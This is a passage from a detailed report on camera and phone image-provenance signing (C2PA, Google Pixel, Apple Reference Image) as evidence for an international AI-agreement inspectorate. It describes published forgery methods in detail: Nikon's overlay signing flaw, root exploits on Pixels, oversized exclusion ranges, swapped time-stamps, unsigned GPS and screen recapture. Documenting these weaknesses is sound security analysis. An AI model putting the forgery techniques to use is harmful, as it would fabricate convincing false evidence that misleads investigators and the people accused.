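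Very little of the scheme has been built so far. Jang made a prototype from a small camera module, a programmable chip and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to test the tags on the link. Computing the tag for one frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels took about 10 million clock cycles, so video at 30 frames a second would need about 300 million cycles a second, more than the design could reach on that chip. Jang concluded that the scheme needs dedicated cryptographic hardware, and now proposes to build it on phone processors that already have such hardware. The full encrypted link, the enclave and the C2PA signing are planned for later stages.

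Speed is mostly a problem for video. A chip running at 100 million cycles a second could tag a single still in a tenth of a second, which most photographers would tolerate.

### Apple Reference Image

Apple put the signing key earlier in the capture process, in the sensor itself. The feature, called Apple Reference Image, is available on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which went on sale on September 18, 2026. It works only with the main camera, and only if the user turns it on in the settings and then selects Reference mode. It doesn't use C2PA.

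Apple avoids the dilemma of early and late signing with a two-step process modeled on film photography. The phone makes a signed "digital negative", which Apple's servers later develop into a viewable picture.

To make the negative, the phone restarts the sensor in a special mode through a *secure boot*, a start-up process that checks software before running it. In this mode, the sensor signs the pixel values immediately after capturing them, and its firmware can't change those values. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, writes that each sensor generates its own key on the factory line and never releases the private half. The pixels are already signed when they reach the operating system. Someone who took over the operating system or fed false data into the link couldn't make the sensor's signature match.

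Some information about a picture, such as the digital zoom setting and the focal length, comes from parts of the phone other than the sensor. The Secure Enclave, Apple's protected processor, signs these values separately, and they can't alter the pixels. According to *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026), a factory record links the keys of the sensor and the Secure Enclave, so a later check can confirm that both belong to the same phone. This should expose a genuine sensor that someone has moved into another device.

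#### Two limits on the time

Apple uses signed time tokens, not the phone's clock, to establish when a photograph was taken. The phone requests a token from an Apple service every 15 minutes on average worldwide and keeps the latest one. When the user takes a photograph, that token goes into the data that the sensor signs. Nobody could have had the token before the service issued it, so the photograph can't be older than the token. After the capture, the phone requests another token, which sets the latest possible time of capture.

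If the employee's phone is offline from 8:50 until 19:30, the reference image shows that the employee took the photograph at some point in those 10 hours and 40 minutes, which is much less precise than the Pixel's 14:02. But the inspectorate may care more about the earliest possible time than about precision. To show a breach, it has to establish that the racks were there *after* the agreement took effect. A standard C2PA time-stamp can't establish that, because it sets only the latest possible time. Apple's method also sets the earliest, so a photograph from last year can't pass as one from this November.

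Rechsteiner reports that if the earlier token fails its check, Apple substitutes March 31, 2026, because the feature didn't exist before then. The photograph remains usable, but the window for its capture time could grow to many months.

#### Developing the negative

The phone stores the negative as a DNG, a common format for raw photographs. When the user asks for a reference image, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers that, according to Apple, process users' data without letting anyone see it, including Apple. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong together. They then demosaic the negative, adjust the tones and compress the result into a JPEG, which Apple's signing service signs.

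In the four-pixel example, the sensor signs the hash 16. The server confirms that signature, doubles the dark pixel from 12 to 24, and has the signing service sign the new hash, 28. The final signature therefore covers a viewable picture that the untrusted part of the phone had no chance to change. This also answers much of the complaint by Young and colleagues, since the processing happens in a data center and the raw data comes from a sensor that the phone's owner doesn't control.

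An inspector still has to trust the servers to develop the picture faithfully. Apple says, in a passage quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), that experts can examine the software that does this. Rechsteiner adds that a tamper-evident public log records every version in use. This is a stronger assurance than camera makers usually give about their firmware. But one American company still certifies the sensors, runs the servers and signs the results, and a government whose developer was accused might well object to that.

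The servers also run a neural network that scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of a real Apple sensor. Apple can revoke a single photograph, or all of a sensor's images if they drift too far from what it expects. Gregory thinks Apple is right to keep the model's details secret, because publishing them would help forgers. But revocation could complicate a dispute. If Apple revoked the employee's sensor because of other pictures, the photograph of the racks would be revoked too, and outsiders couldn't examine the model behind the decision.

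The final signature combines two algorithms, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87. ML-DSA is a post-quantum algorithm, and version 2.3 of C2PA has none. The combination protects pictures Apple has already signed, but if someone found a weakness in the algorithm the sensor uses, forged negatives might still reach the servers with valid signatures. The neural network would then be the main defense.

#### What the photographer ends up with

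The user gets an ordinary photo they can edit and a fixed reference image to compare it with. If an employee crops a colleague out of the ordinary photo, the colleague is still in the reference image. After development, the negative goes into the deleted photos and disappears 30 days later unless the user restores it. An inspectorate that wanted its own experts to study the raw data would have to ask for it promptly.

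The employee can also leave the negative undeveloped for as long as necessary, or pass it on undeveloped. Viewing a reference image currently requires an Apple device with version 27 of its operating system, and a C2PA validator isn't enough. Apple does let other developers build viewers into their apps for those systems.

Apple presents all this as an improvement on C2PA, arguing that someone can compromise C2PA at any point in the editing chain without the viewer noticing. That criticism is fair for edited pictures but doesn't apply to an original straight from a camera, which has no editing chain. Apple's objection to signing late is more serious for the rack photograph, and it applies to the Pixel as well as to dedicated cameras.

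### What is available, and what the law requires

The table compares the built-in systems as of December 2026. The phone entries follow Google's and Apple's published designs, and Apple's regional limits are those it announced at launch.

| Device | Stills | Video or audio | Where it signs | Source of time | Network | Unavailable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon cameras with C2PA | Yes, on certain models | Video on some Sony models | In the camera, after processing | Usually the camera's clock | Not needed to sign once the certificate is installed | Varies by maker and model |
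| Google Pixel 10 | JPEGs from Pixel Camera | Not part of the published design | In the Titan M2 chip, after processing | Trusted clock in the phone | Not needed at capture, if the phone has synchronized its clock and stayed on | No exclusions announced |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Main camera, in Reference mode | No | In the sensor, then on Apple's servers | Tokens from before and after capture | Not needed at capture, but needed to develop the image | China; also the EU, for capture only |

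The last column matters more for an international agreement than for most uses of a camera. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) attributed the exclusion of China to regulatory requirements. People in the EU could develop and view reference images, but not take them. An agreement on AI training would presumably have to cover data centers in both China and the EU, so an inspectorate that accepted only Apple's format could not take recordings from many of the employees it most needed to hear from.

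The other large gap is video, which neither phone's published design covers. An inspector could learn much more about where the racks are from a continuous video of the walk from the building's entrance than from a single frame. To sign that video, the employee would need one of the Sony models or a separate app, which would have the weaknesses of signing later in the process.

Google announced the Pixel 11, the successor to the Pixel 10, on August 12, 2026 (Simons, 2026, *The Google Pixel 11 series is here*). It has a newer main processor, the Tensor G6. A signature's security depends on the phone's chip and software, so an inspector shouldn't assume that an analysis of one model holds for the next. Samsung adopted Content Credentials with the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, but used them to label pictures that people had made or edited with its AI tools. Such a label helps a reader spot a synthetic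 picture but doesn't show that an ordinary photograph is genuine.

Signing at capture is still voluntary for manufacturers, but that will change in California for cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from January 1, 2028. AB 853, a 2025 law that amended the state's AI Transparency Act, requires makers of these devices to give users the option of including a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device, and the time and date. The devices must embed such records by default. Both requirements apply only as far as they are technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards.

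The law specifies what the record must contain, but not how securely the device must protect a key or where it must get the time. A maker might therefore be able to comply with an app that signs at the end of the process and reads the time from a clock the user can set. Many more employees would then have a record attached to their photographs without planning for it, but the inspectorate would have to look up each device model to find out how reliable the record was.

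## How have false images received valid signatures?

In each case below, the cryptography worked but an assumption around it failed, such as that the key would stay secret or that a camera would sign only its own pictures. Researchers made these forgeries to demonstrate the weaknesses and then announced them. The cases therefore show what is possible, but not how often anyone does it for gain, since a serious forger would keep quiet.

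### Keys that got out

Camera makers' early systems failed because outsiders could extract their secret keys. In 2010 the Russian software company ElcomSoft announced that its researcher Dmitry Sklyarov had extracted the keys from Canon's authentication system, and in 2011 the company did the same with Nikon's. Both times it published obviously doctored pictures that the maker's own software accepted as originals. Makers cannot easily replace a key in cameras they have already sold.

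Under C2PA's design, a security chip can keep the signing key from leaving the device, and the certificate authority can revoke the certificate if someone compromises the key anyway. In the cases since 2025, however, researchers got valid signatures without extracting a key, and revocation worked badly.

### A camera that signed someone else's picture

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a firmware update on August 27, 2025. It aimed the service mainly at media organizations and at creators who need people to trust their work.

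The Z6III also has an overlay function, which blends a new exposure with an earlier picture from the memory card. The camera signed the result as its own picture without checking where the earlier one came from. The photographer Adam Horshack discovered this within about a week. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how he used a picture from a second Z6III on which signing was not active. The signed result read "Hacked by Horshack!" and passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check, although the signing camera had contributed nothing visible to it.

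The four-pixel picture shows why no later check could catch this. The values 12, 200, 45 and 90 give a hash of 16 whether they came from the sensor or from a file on the card. The camera signs 16 in both cases, and both signatures are valid.

Horshack soon had the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to the explanation quoted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, this was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen. An analyst would therefore have found none of the traces that a screen leaves in a photograph. The colors came out wrong, which Horshack attributed to unfinished conversion software rather than any defense in the camera.

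The flaw looks fixable. PetaPixel suggested that the camera block unsigned pictures from being used in an overlay, and Horshack suggested that it not sign overlays at all. Nikon could also follow the C2PA rule for editing programs and list the older picture as an ingredient, so viewers could see that part of the image came from elsewhere.

The certificates already in use were harder to deal with. Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service, but this only stopped owners from installing new certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera with a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would delete the certificate.

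Later that month, Nikon emailed users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This was the right decision, because nobody could tell which signatures were on genuine images, but it meant that honest photographers lost their proof too. If the employee had photographed the undeclared racks with a Z6III in the first week of September 2025, the signature would have become worthless, and the developer's lawyers could have quoted Nikon's email to challenge the picture.

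People checking pictures also wouldn't learn of the revocation by default. Horshack found that the available validators didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. With the check switched on, the forged pictures failed validation. PetaPixel reports that Horshack asked the developers of one open-source validator to turn the check on by default, a change Nikon couldn't make itself.

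*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, dated April 2026, reports that Adobe's Inspect tool still described the pug image's signature as valid more than six months after the certificate was revoked. Another validator, Verifieddit, described the signature as invalid. Neither tool showed that the issuer had revoked the certificate. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025, which is less than six months before April 2026, so its count is correct only if it starts from Nikon's September email.

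Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The camera's next firmware update, version 2.01, came out on October 14. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes to remote controls and lens settings and fixes for several exposure and autofocus bugs, but nothing about signing.

### A phone that its owner had taken over

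Google designed its Pixel phones with much stronger protection. The Titan M2 security chip stores the key, and Google issues a certificate only after the phone has attested to its condition. In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan still managed to publish an AI-generated picture that validators identified as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) explains that he targeted the app because it has C2PA's highest security rating, which makes a weakness there more important than one in a lower-rated product.

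Buchanan never extracted the key and didn't need to, because the chip signs data it receives from the operating system along with a request that appears to come from a particular app. It can't check that data against the scene. In the four-pixel example, the chip holds the private key, 7. If the operating system sends it the hash 16 to sign, it returns 25, whether 16 came from a photograph of server racks or from a generated picture. Someone with complete control of the operating system, known as *root* access, can therefore have the chip sign anything without extracting the key.

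Attestation is supposed to prevent this, and it does catch people who take control of a phone in the ordinary way, by unlocking it and installing a modified system. Android lets owners unlock many phones, but an unlocked phone reports that it is unlocked, and Google then refuses to give it signing certificates.

An *exploit*, which takes advantage of a flaw in the software or hardware, can give someone the same control after the phone has started normally. The phone still correctly reports that it is locked, that it started the manufacturer's own system and that it has a certain security update. The report contains no reliable sign that somebody took over the system afterward, so Google's servers issue the certificates as usual.

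The design relies on updates to limit the damage. Once Google has fixed a known flaw, its servers can refuse certificates to phones that lack the fix. But when Buchanan published, exploits that worked on fully updated Pixel phones were publicly available. Buchanan attributes this partly to large language models, which help people find flaws faster than Google can ship patches. Governments and companies that break into phones for the police also keep private collections of exploits, which can use flaws Google doesn't know about and so can't patch.

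Buchanan had originally forged the picture with a physical attack on a phone's hardware, which works regardless of software updates. Equipment for such attacks is cheap, and a manufacturer usually can't repair the hardware of phones already sold. Updates can sometimes help, though. The attack also worked on an inexpensive Samsung phone until a security update turned on an additional protection.

The evidence on the newest hardware is less direct. Buchanan reports personally testing the public software exploit on two older models, the Pixel 8a and 9a. The argument about attestation applies to any Android phone that relies on it, but a forger would still need an exploit for the particular model. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a hacking contest in October paid $560,000 for exploits against the Pixel 10, but a winning exploit may not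 give the control needed to forge a signature.

Buchanan reported the problems to the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. The only public response from Google that Buchanan records involved a forged video that YouTube had labelled "captured with a camera". The label disappeared on the day the article came out, and Buchanan then linked to another forgery. Lynch and Hanna had relied on keeping the app and the operating system up to date, but Buchanan's forgeries show that this isn't always enough.

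Google's privacy design may also make forgeries harder to invalidate. Nikon could reasonably revoke every certificate it had issued, because its service had run for little more than a week on a single camera model. Each Pixel certificate signs only one picture, so revoking the certificate of a known forgery would presumably leave the forger's other pictures valid. Revoking every certificate from the affected months would invalidate those too, but it would also discredit a vast number of genuine photographs and possibly the employee's evidence.

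The signature on a Pixel photograph of the racks looks the same whether or not a public exploit worked on that model when the photograph was taken. An inspector can still consider the date, because a photograph from a week when such an exploit worked is weaker evidence than one from a week when none was known.

### Gaps in the standard

Horshack and Buchanan attacked particular products. A team at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County examined the standard as well, working with Neal Krawetz and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. Krawetz develops image-forensics software and has studied C2PA since 2021. The group's full study, also titled *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, covers version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance program. The group also took test pictures with a Pixel 10.

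For part of the work, a *formal analysis*, the researchers wrote C2PA's signing and time-stamping procedures as exact rules about who sends what to whom. They then used a program to work through the ways an exchange could unfold if an attacker could intercept, copy and rearrange the messages but not break the cryptography. If an exchange can end with the camera and the validator holding different values for something they should agree on, the procedure has a gap, even if no one has exploited it.

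The team tested C2PA against five goals. It took two from C2PA's own claims and added three that it considers essential for any such system:

- *Claim integrity*: a validator can detect tampering with the credentials.
- *Weak file integrity*: a validator can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range.
- *Time-stamp agreement*: the camera and the validator agree on the time-stamp.
- *Validator consistency*: validators that use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
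- *Strong file integrity*: a validator can detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata.

The April 2026 white paper concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five, mainly because of revocation. If validators needn't check whether a key has been compromised, a thief can use a stolen key to sign anything, and every guarantee fails. In February, the announcement of a talk on *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* said that C2PA did achieve its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident, and that the formal models showed strong agreement between camera and validator on what the assertions were. If nobody has misused the key that signed a picture, claim integrity holds up much better than the white paper's conclusion suggests.

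#### Time-stamps that someone can replace

A C2PA time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Anyone who has the file can remove the time-stamp and attach another.

On November 10, a time-stamping service certifies that the toy signature, 25, existed that day. On December 1, someone sends 25 to a time-stamping service again and gets a second certificate with the later date. Both certificates are genuine, and the camera's signature matches either one. The team found that validators may accept conflicting time-stamps and that they display the date without warning that it may not be the original.

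If the services are honest, the replacement can only be later than the original, because no service will certify a date in the past. The later time-stamp is strictly accurate, since the signature did exist on December 1, but a reader could mistake it for the date of the photograph. If a signed photograph shows racks from before the AI agreement took effect, someone could give it a time-stamp from afterward and present lawful equipment as a violation, provided that the camera's certificate was still valid on the later date. The developer could also circulate a copy of the employee's photograph with a different date to make the evidence look unreliable.

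The team proposes putting time-stamped statements inside the signed data so that nobody can swap them. Apple's Reference Image already does something similar by having the sensor sign a recent time token together with the picture.

#### Revocation that validators can ignore

The team points out a more private way to check for revocation than C2PA's optional online query. A certificate authority can publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked, and a validator can download the list and search it locally, so nobody learns which certificate it was looking for. Browsers have long used such lists, but C2PA explicitly forbids them and permits only the online query.

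If C2PA permitted such lists, an inspectorate could check for revoked certificates without exposing its investigation.

#### Validators that disagree

The team found problems beyond the pug when it tested several widely used validators. One tool marked some pictures valid that another marked invalid, and the tools gave conflicting results on whether AI had made others. The team attributes these conflicts partly to information missing from the credentials. For example, a claim doesn't include the version of the standard it follows, so each validator has to work out which rules to apply. The standard also lets validators ignore some malformed fields.

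In a dispute over an international agreement, each side could run the photograph through several validators and publish the result it preferred. The parties would do better to agree in advance on one validator and its settings, including whether it checks for revocation. The validator could still be wrong, but neither side could choose one after seeing the results.

#### A location outside the signature

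The Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's GPS coordinates in an exclusion range. The team changed the coordinates in a test photograph without invalidating the signature. The validator ProofMode Verify displayed the false location and didn't detect the change.

For the rack photograph, location may be the most important fact after the racks themselves. Somebody could turn a genuine, signed photograph of a declared hall into false evidence of an undeclared one by changing a few unprotected numbers in its location data. The forger would need only a copy of the file, not a compromised phone or access to the signing key. The team suggests additional signatures that would let people remove a location but not replace it.

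#### Certification on the maker's word

The conformance program might have caught some of these problems, but the team found that it relies largely on what makers report about their own products. It doesn't examine how a product behaves or read its source code, and it sets no security requirements for validators. The Pixel Camera app's high rating therefore presumably reflects a sound design as documented, rather than any attempt by C2PA to break into the phone.

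Young and colleagues are more positive about the program. They write that since version 2.3 it defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates, and that a public registry lists conforming products. Those levels cover products that sign, so they don't address the complaint about validators. Young and colleagues also ask C2PA to update its trusted lists after security incidents and to keep commissioning people to attack its specifications and products.

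#### What has changed since

The team says version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of its suggestions, though the white paper doesn't list them. One change to the phone probably involves Exif metadata, since the February announcement criticized the first version of the Pixel 10 software for leaving it out of the signed claim. The GPS result shows that any such change was incomplete.

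C2PA advertised version 2.3 as adding support for live video and more file types, a more detailed editing history and better links to information stored online. But according to the white paper, versions 2.2 to 2.4 all have the vulnerabilities, and version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of the team's concerns.

### Lottery numbers before the draw

In October 2026 Buchanan published a photograph of a EuroMillions ticket showing the winning numbers for August 28. The photograph had a valid signature and a trusted time-stamp from several hours before the draw. It was visibly doctored, as Buchanan acknowledges in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026), but the validators reported no problems.

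Buchanan, who could already make a Pixel sign arbitrary data, set an exclusion range that covered the entire file. This broke the assumption that a signature always covers the picture. The time-stamping service had worked correctly.

In the four-pixel example, if the exclusion range covers every value, there is nothing to add up, so the hash is 0 for any picture. The camera signs 0, and the service certifies the time of that signature. The signature and the timestamp both remain valid even if every pixel later changes.

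This makes new content look *old*, which replacing a time-stamp does not. A forger could obtain a signed and time-stamped file in November, wait until the developer announced a model in December, and then add details from the announcement to a monitor in the picture. The inspectorate would seem to have a photograph from someone who knew those details a month early, and such early knowledge makes an insider believable.

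A validator could easily reject a file that excludes everything from the signature. Partial exclusions are harder to screen, because in some formats a small unprotected part can change how the whole picture looks. Banning all exclusions wouldn't work, because some parts of a file have to change after signing. A PNG file, for example, contains checksums that must change when the manifest is inserted, which would invalidate any signature that covered them. Buchanan recommends that C2PA specify which parts of each format a signer may leave unsigned, and require validators to enforce the list.

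The tools seem partly at fault. Version 2.3 already requires a validator to check that the exclusion range around the manifest contains only the manifest and padding, but Buchanan's contained a whole photograph. Buchanan notes that Krawetz had publicly criticized large exclusion ranges in June 2025, more than a year earlier.

### Who could do it?

A hobbyist could have exploited the Nikon flaw. Horshack needed a camera that anyone could buy and, for the AI-generated picture, some programming skill. To change an unprotected location or replace a time-stamp, a forger needs only the file.

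Forging a Pixel signature normally takes more skill or money, but the difficulty varies from month to month. While a public exploit works, almost anyone with the right phone can do it. After Google fixes the flaw, a forger needs an unpublished exploit or the skill to attack the hardware. The $560,000 paid for Pixel 10 exploits is a rough guide to the price of an unpublished one. That would deter a prankster but is a small expense for a government or a company that trains very large AI models.

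There is also evidence that capable attackers already have such exploits. In September 2026, Google confirmed that attackers had used a modem-related flaw against a "limited" number of Pixel phones (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Pixel phones were exploited in 'targeted' attack related to modem*). The attacks had no known connection to signatures, but they show that somebody was prepared to use a rare exploit on a few chosen people.

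Criminals also have a commercial reason to fake camera input, because banks and other companies ask customers to prove their identity with a live selfie. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes a toolkit that passes off stored photographs and videos as a live camera feed during these checks. An ordinary signing app that accepts whatever the operating system presents as the camera also assumes that the feed is live, so a forger might be able to adapt tools that fraudsters have already paid for.

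Young and colleagues expect sophisticated actors, including states and organized crime, to be able to defeat every existing method of authenticating media. The inspectorate has to take this seriously because its likely opponents are states and rich companies. A rival government might want to provoke an inspection of an innocent developer. A guilty developer might send in a forged photograph of an empty hall to embarrass the inspectors and discredit the next employee who comes forward with a genuine photograph.

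### Would signing in the sensor have stopped it?

Signing in the sensor, as Apple now does, would have prevented the most dramatic forgeries but not the problems with dates, locations and revocation.

| Assumption that failed | Who could exploit it | Would sensor-level signing have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| The key stays secret (early Canon and Nikon systems) | A skilled laboratory | Only if the sensor protected its key better |
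| The camera signs only its own pictures (Nikon Z6III) | A hobbyist with the camera | Yes, because the imported pixels would not match what the sensor signed |
| Nobody has taken over the operating system (Pixel) | Anyone while a public exploit works, otherwise a well-funded group or a hardware specialist | Yes, for the pixels |
| Validators reject revoked certificates | Anyone with a compromised camera or key | No |
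| The signature covers the location (Pixel 10 Pro) | Anyone with a copy of the file | No, because a sensor measures light and not location |
| The time-stamp is the original one | Anyone with a copy of the file | Not alone, though a time token inside the signed data sets an earliest date |
| The signature covers the picture (the lottery ticket) | Someone who already controls the signing process | Yes, if the sensor always signs every pixel |

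The benefit also depends on which signatures the inspector's software accepts. If it accepts a picture without a sensor's signature, a forger could use a device that signs later in the process. The inspectorate would have to decide which devices it trusts and treat signatures from the others as weaker evidence.

A well-equipped state could still try to extract a sensor's key in a laboratory, or look for a flaw in the servers that develop the picture. Both would probably be much harder than taking over a phone's operating system. A few weeks before Apple released its system, Buchanan expected that Apple's control of both hardware and software would give it a significant advantage, and that the easiest remaining attacks might then be optical, such as photographing a screen.

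## What does a valid signature prove about the scene?

Suppose now that nobody has broken anything. The camera keeps its key secret and signs only its own pictures, every authority on the trust list has done its job, and the employee's photograph of the racks passes every check. To conclude from it that the developer is breaking the agreement, the inspectorate still has to accept seven separate claims, which form a kind of ladder:

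1. The bytes have not changed since somebody signed them.
2. The key that signed them belongs to a signer on the trust list.
3. A real sensor recorded the picture.
4. The sensor recorded it at about the stated time.
5. The camera was at the stated place.
6. The light came from a real scene, not from a picture of one.
7. The scene means what the employee says it means, so the racks are real, in use and undeclared.

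A mathematical check of the signature shows whether the bytes changed and which key signed them. Establishing that a sensor recorded the picture also depends on the design of the device, and establishing that the racks are undeclared requires facts about the facility that no camera can record.

In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recommend judging each authentication method by the particular claim it can support, and matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A photograph that a real sensor probably took in November might justify a closer look at the developer's power bills, but not a public accusation against a government.

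The table shows how far each design gets if nobody has tampered with it.

| Claim | Signing app on an ordinary device | Cameras with C2PA | Pixel 10 | iPhone 18 Pro in Reference mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged bytes | Yes, outside any exclusion range | Yes, outside any exclusion range | Yes, outside any exclusion range | Yes |
| Listed key | If the app has a certificate from a listed authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, under Apple's own scheme |
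| Real sensor | No | Yes, if the firmware works as intended | Yes, if the app and operating system are intact | Yes, because the sensor signs |
| Stated time | Latest possible time, with a time-stamp | The camera's clock, or a latest possible time with a time-stamp | The phone's trusted clock | Earliest and latest possible times |
| Stated place | At best a GPS reading | At best a GPS reading | Coordinates, but outside the signature on the Pixel 10 Pro | No location |
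| Real scene | No | Only with a depth check such as Sony's | Not part of the published design | Not part of the published design |
| Stated meaning | No | No | No | No |

A protected link like the one Jang proposes would strengthen the "real sensor" row for a phone like the Pixel but would not change the later rows.

Editing programs also sign files, so an inspector who assumes that a listed signer must be a camera can be wrong. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 synthetic images, gave each one an invisible watermark that identified it as AI-made, and signed it with a manifest that described only a human edit. The manifest was valid because C2PA doesn't require a signer to disclose that a picture is synthetic. The watermark detector also worked correctly, so each image passed two checks with contradictory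 results, and neither tool used the other's result.

Nemecek and colleagues signed with a homemade certificate, so a validator would have reported the signer as untrusted. But a listed editing program could leave out the same statement. They propose checking both the credentials and the watermark and comparing the results, a method that correctly sorted all 3,500 of their test images. The inspectorate could do this cheaply, though researchers have shown that attackers can remove some watermarks or transplant them onto other pictures. An AI watermark in the rack photograph would therefore be a reason to investigate, not proof that the employee lied.

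### The stated time and place

A trusted timestamp shows when a picture was taken, but the scene in it may be older. Apple's method prevents anyone from passing off last year's file as a new one, but someone could display last year's photograph of the racks on a screen and take a new picture of it, and the new file would correctly be dated November. In most photographs, something visible, such as the weather or a poster, might contradict a false date, but a server hall usually has no windows and looks the same at any hour and in any season.

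Location is harder to prove. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scoop* that GPS is unavailable indoors and that cheap tools can fake its signals outdoors. Apple leaves location out of its scheme, and Gregory approves because location data can be inaccurate and can endanger the photographer. For this employee, though, the whole accusation depends on which hall the picture shows.

The shape of a room could substitute for GPS as evidence of location. In *place authentication*, a verifier compares a new depth measurement with an earlier three-dimensional record of the place. Kawachi and Matsuura (2026), in *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication*, tested whether such a system can recognize depth data that an AI model has estimated from ordinary public photographs. They measured their detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more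 suspicious than a random genuine file, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.997 when the attacker had only an estimate of the camera's optical settings, but it fell to between 0.54 and 0.61 when the attacker knew them exactly. Retraining recovered only part of the loss. The attack requires replacing the depth data after it leaves the sensor, so a device that protected the data from the sensor onward would prevent it.

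The method can't confirm the employee's claim, because inspectors won't have enrolled a hall that was never declared. It might help refute a false claim if inspectors had enrolled the declared halls on earlier visits, since they could then check whether the "undeclared" hall matched one of them. But the system in the study accepts only views within 20 centimeters and 12 degrees of an enrolled viewpoint, and rows of identical cabinets probably make halls easy to confuse.

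### Photographing a picture

In a *recapture*, someone uses a genuine signing camera to photograph a screen or a print. The camera still works as its maker promised, because it signs whatever image its sensor records, whether the light comes from the scene itself or from a picture of it.

In *Solutions to Deepfakes*, Vilesov, Tian and colleagues (2024) photographed an AI-generated picture with the signing app ProofMode, and the photograph passed verification. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) calls such recapture a potential major flaw in signing at capture. The same problem arises when a microphone records a loudspeaker.

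People are bad at noticing when a photograph is a picture of a screen. Liu and colleagues showed 43 adults 16 photographs each, half of them originals and half recaptured from a large, good-quality television, after explaining the difference. The participants got 50.15% right, about what they would get by guessing. An inspector who isn't expecting a recapture would presumably do no better, though the participants were students with an average age of 24, not image analysts.

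Software that looks for signs of AI generation can't reliably identify recaptured fakes, because recapture also damages the traces it needs. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 detectors on pictures scanned from prints or photographed from paper, screens and projections. Sixteen became worse at recognizing the synthetic pictures, and two of those went from catching about 90% of the fakes to less than 2%. A recaptured fake can therefore have both a valid camera signature and a clean result from a detector, and an inspector might mistake these for two independent reasons to believe it.

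### Checking for depth

A camera that measures distance should be able to distinguish a real server hall from an image of one on a flat screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses this idea. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera records information that helps show whether the subject was three-dimensional. After the photographer uploads the picture, Sony can issue a report, with a shareable link, stating that the camera captured a real subject and not an image on a screen. The version for individual photographers covers only still images and requires a paid license, which the employee would have to install before taking the picture.

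Sony is clear about the limit of the service, which verifies how a photograph came about and not whether it shows what someone claims.

*Scoop* describes a similar check, built on two phones, and measures its errors. A distance test alone would flag every wall and floor, so the system compares two depth maps, one from a sensor that times reflected light and one from an AI model that estimates depth from the photograph alone. For a real hall, both maps show a long aisle. For a television showing a hall, the model's map still shows one, but the sensor's map shows a flat surface about two meters away, and the system highlights the mismatch.

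On an iPhone 14 Pro, the system caught 94.8% of misleading recaptures. On a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, which has a different type of depth sensor and poorer calibration, it caught 74.0% and wrongly flagged 17.8% of ordinary scenes. When the researchers reduced the resolution of the iPhone's depth maps, the system caught 90.9% and its false alarm rate also rose to 17.8%. Most of these false alarms were in scenes full of flat surfaces, so a row of cabinets with identical flat doors may also trigger them. The sensors have a range of only about eight meters, shorter than many server aisles.

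*Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara, 2026) describes laboratory attacks that defeated depth checks based on infrared. Those checks depend on the color camera and the depth sensor capturing the same thing, and in the attacks they did not. The paper proposes taking both the picture and the depth from a single sensor of a type already common in phones. In the paper's tests, this method caught every recapture and rejected no genuine picture, but nobody has yet had much time to attack it.

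Other detectors work without a depth sensor by checking the picture itself for traces of a screen, such as *moiré*, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera's grid of pixels overlaps with a display's. In *Mitigating S-RAHA*, Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026) trained one on smartphone pictures and tested it on 450 more. It was about 99% accurate, missing 0.9% of the recaptures and wrongly flagging 1.8% of the originals. The misses involved high-end OLED screens, which a serious forger can afford. The false alarms included pictures taken under LED or fluorescent light and pictures of reflective surfaces, both common in a data center. The researchers had not yet validated the detector on printed photographs.

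A detector that scores well on one kind of subject may do worse on another. Vinogradov (2026), in *Receipt Replay OOD*, trained three detectors on photographs of identity documents and then tested them on shop receipts, which are also flat, creased and covered in text. Their AUCs were 0.87 to 0.90 on the documents but fell to 0.82, 0.65 and 0.48 on the receipts, the last no better than guessing. An inspectorate would need to test a detector on pictures of server halls before relying on it.

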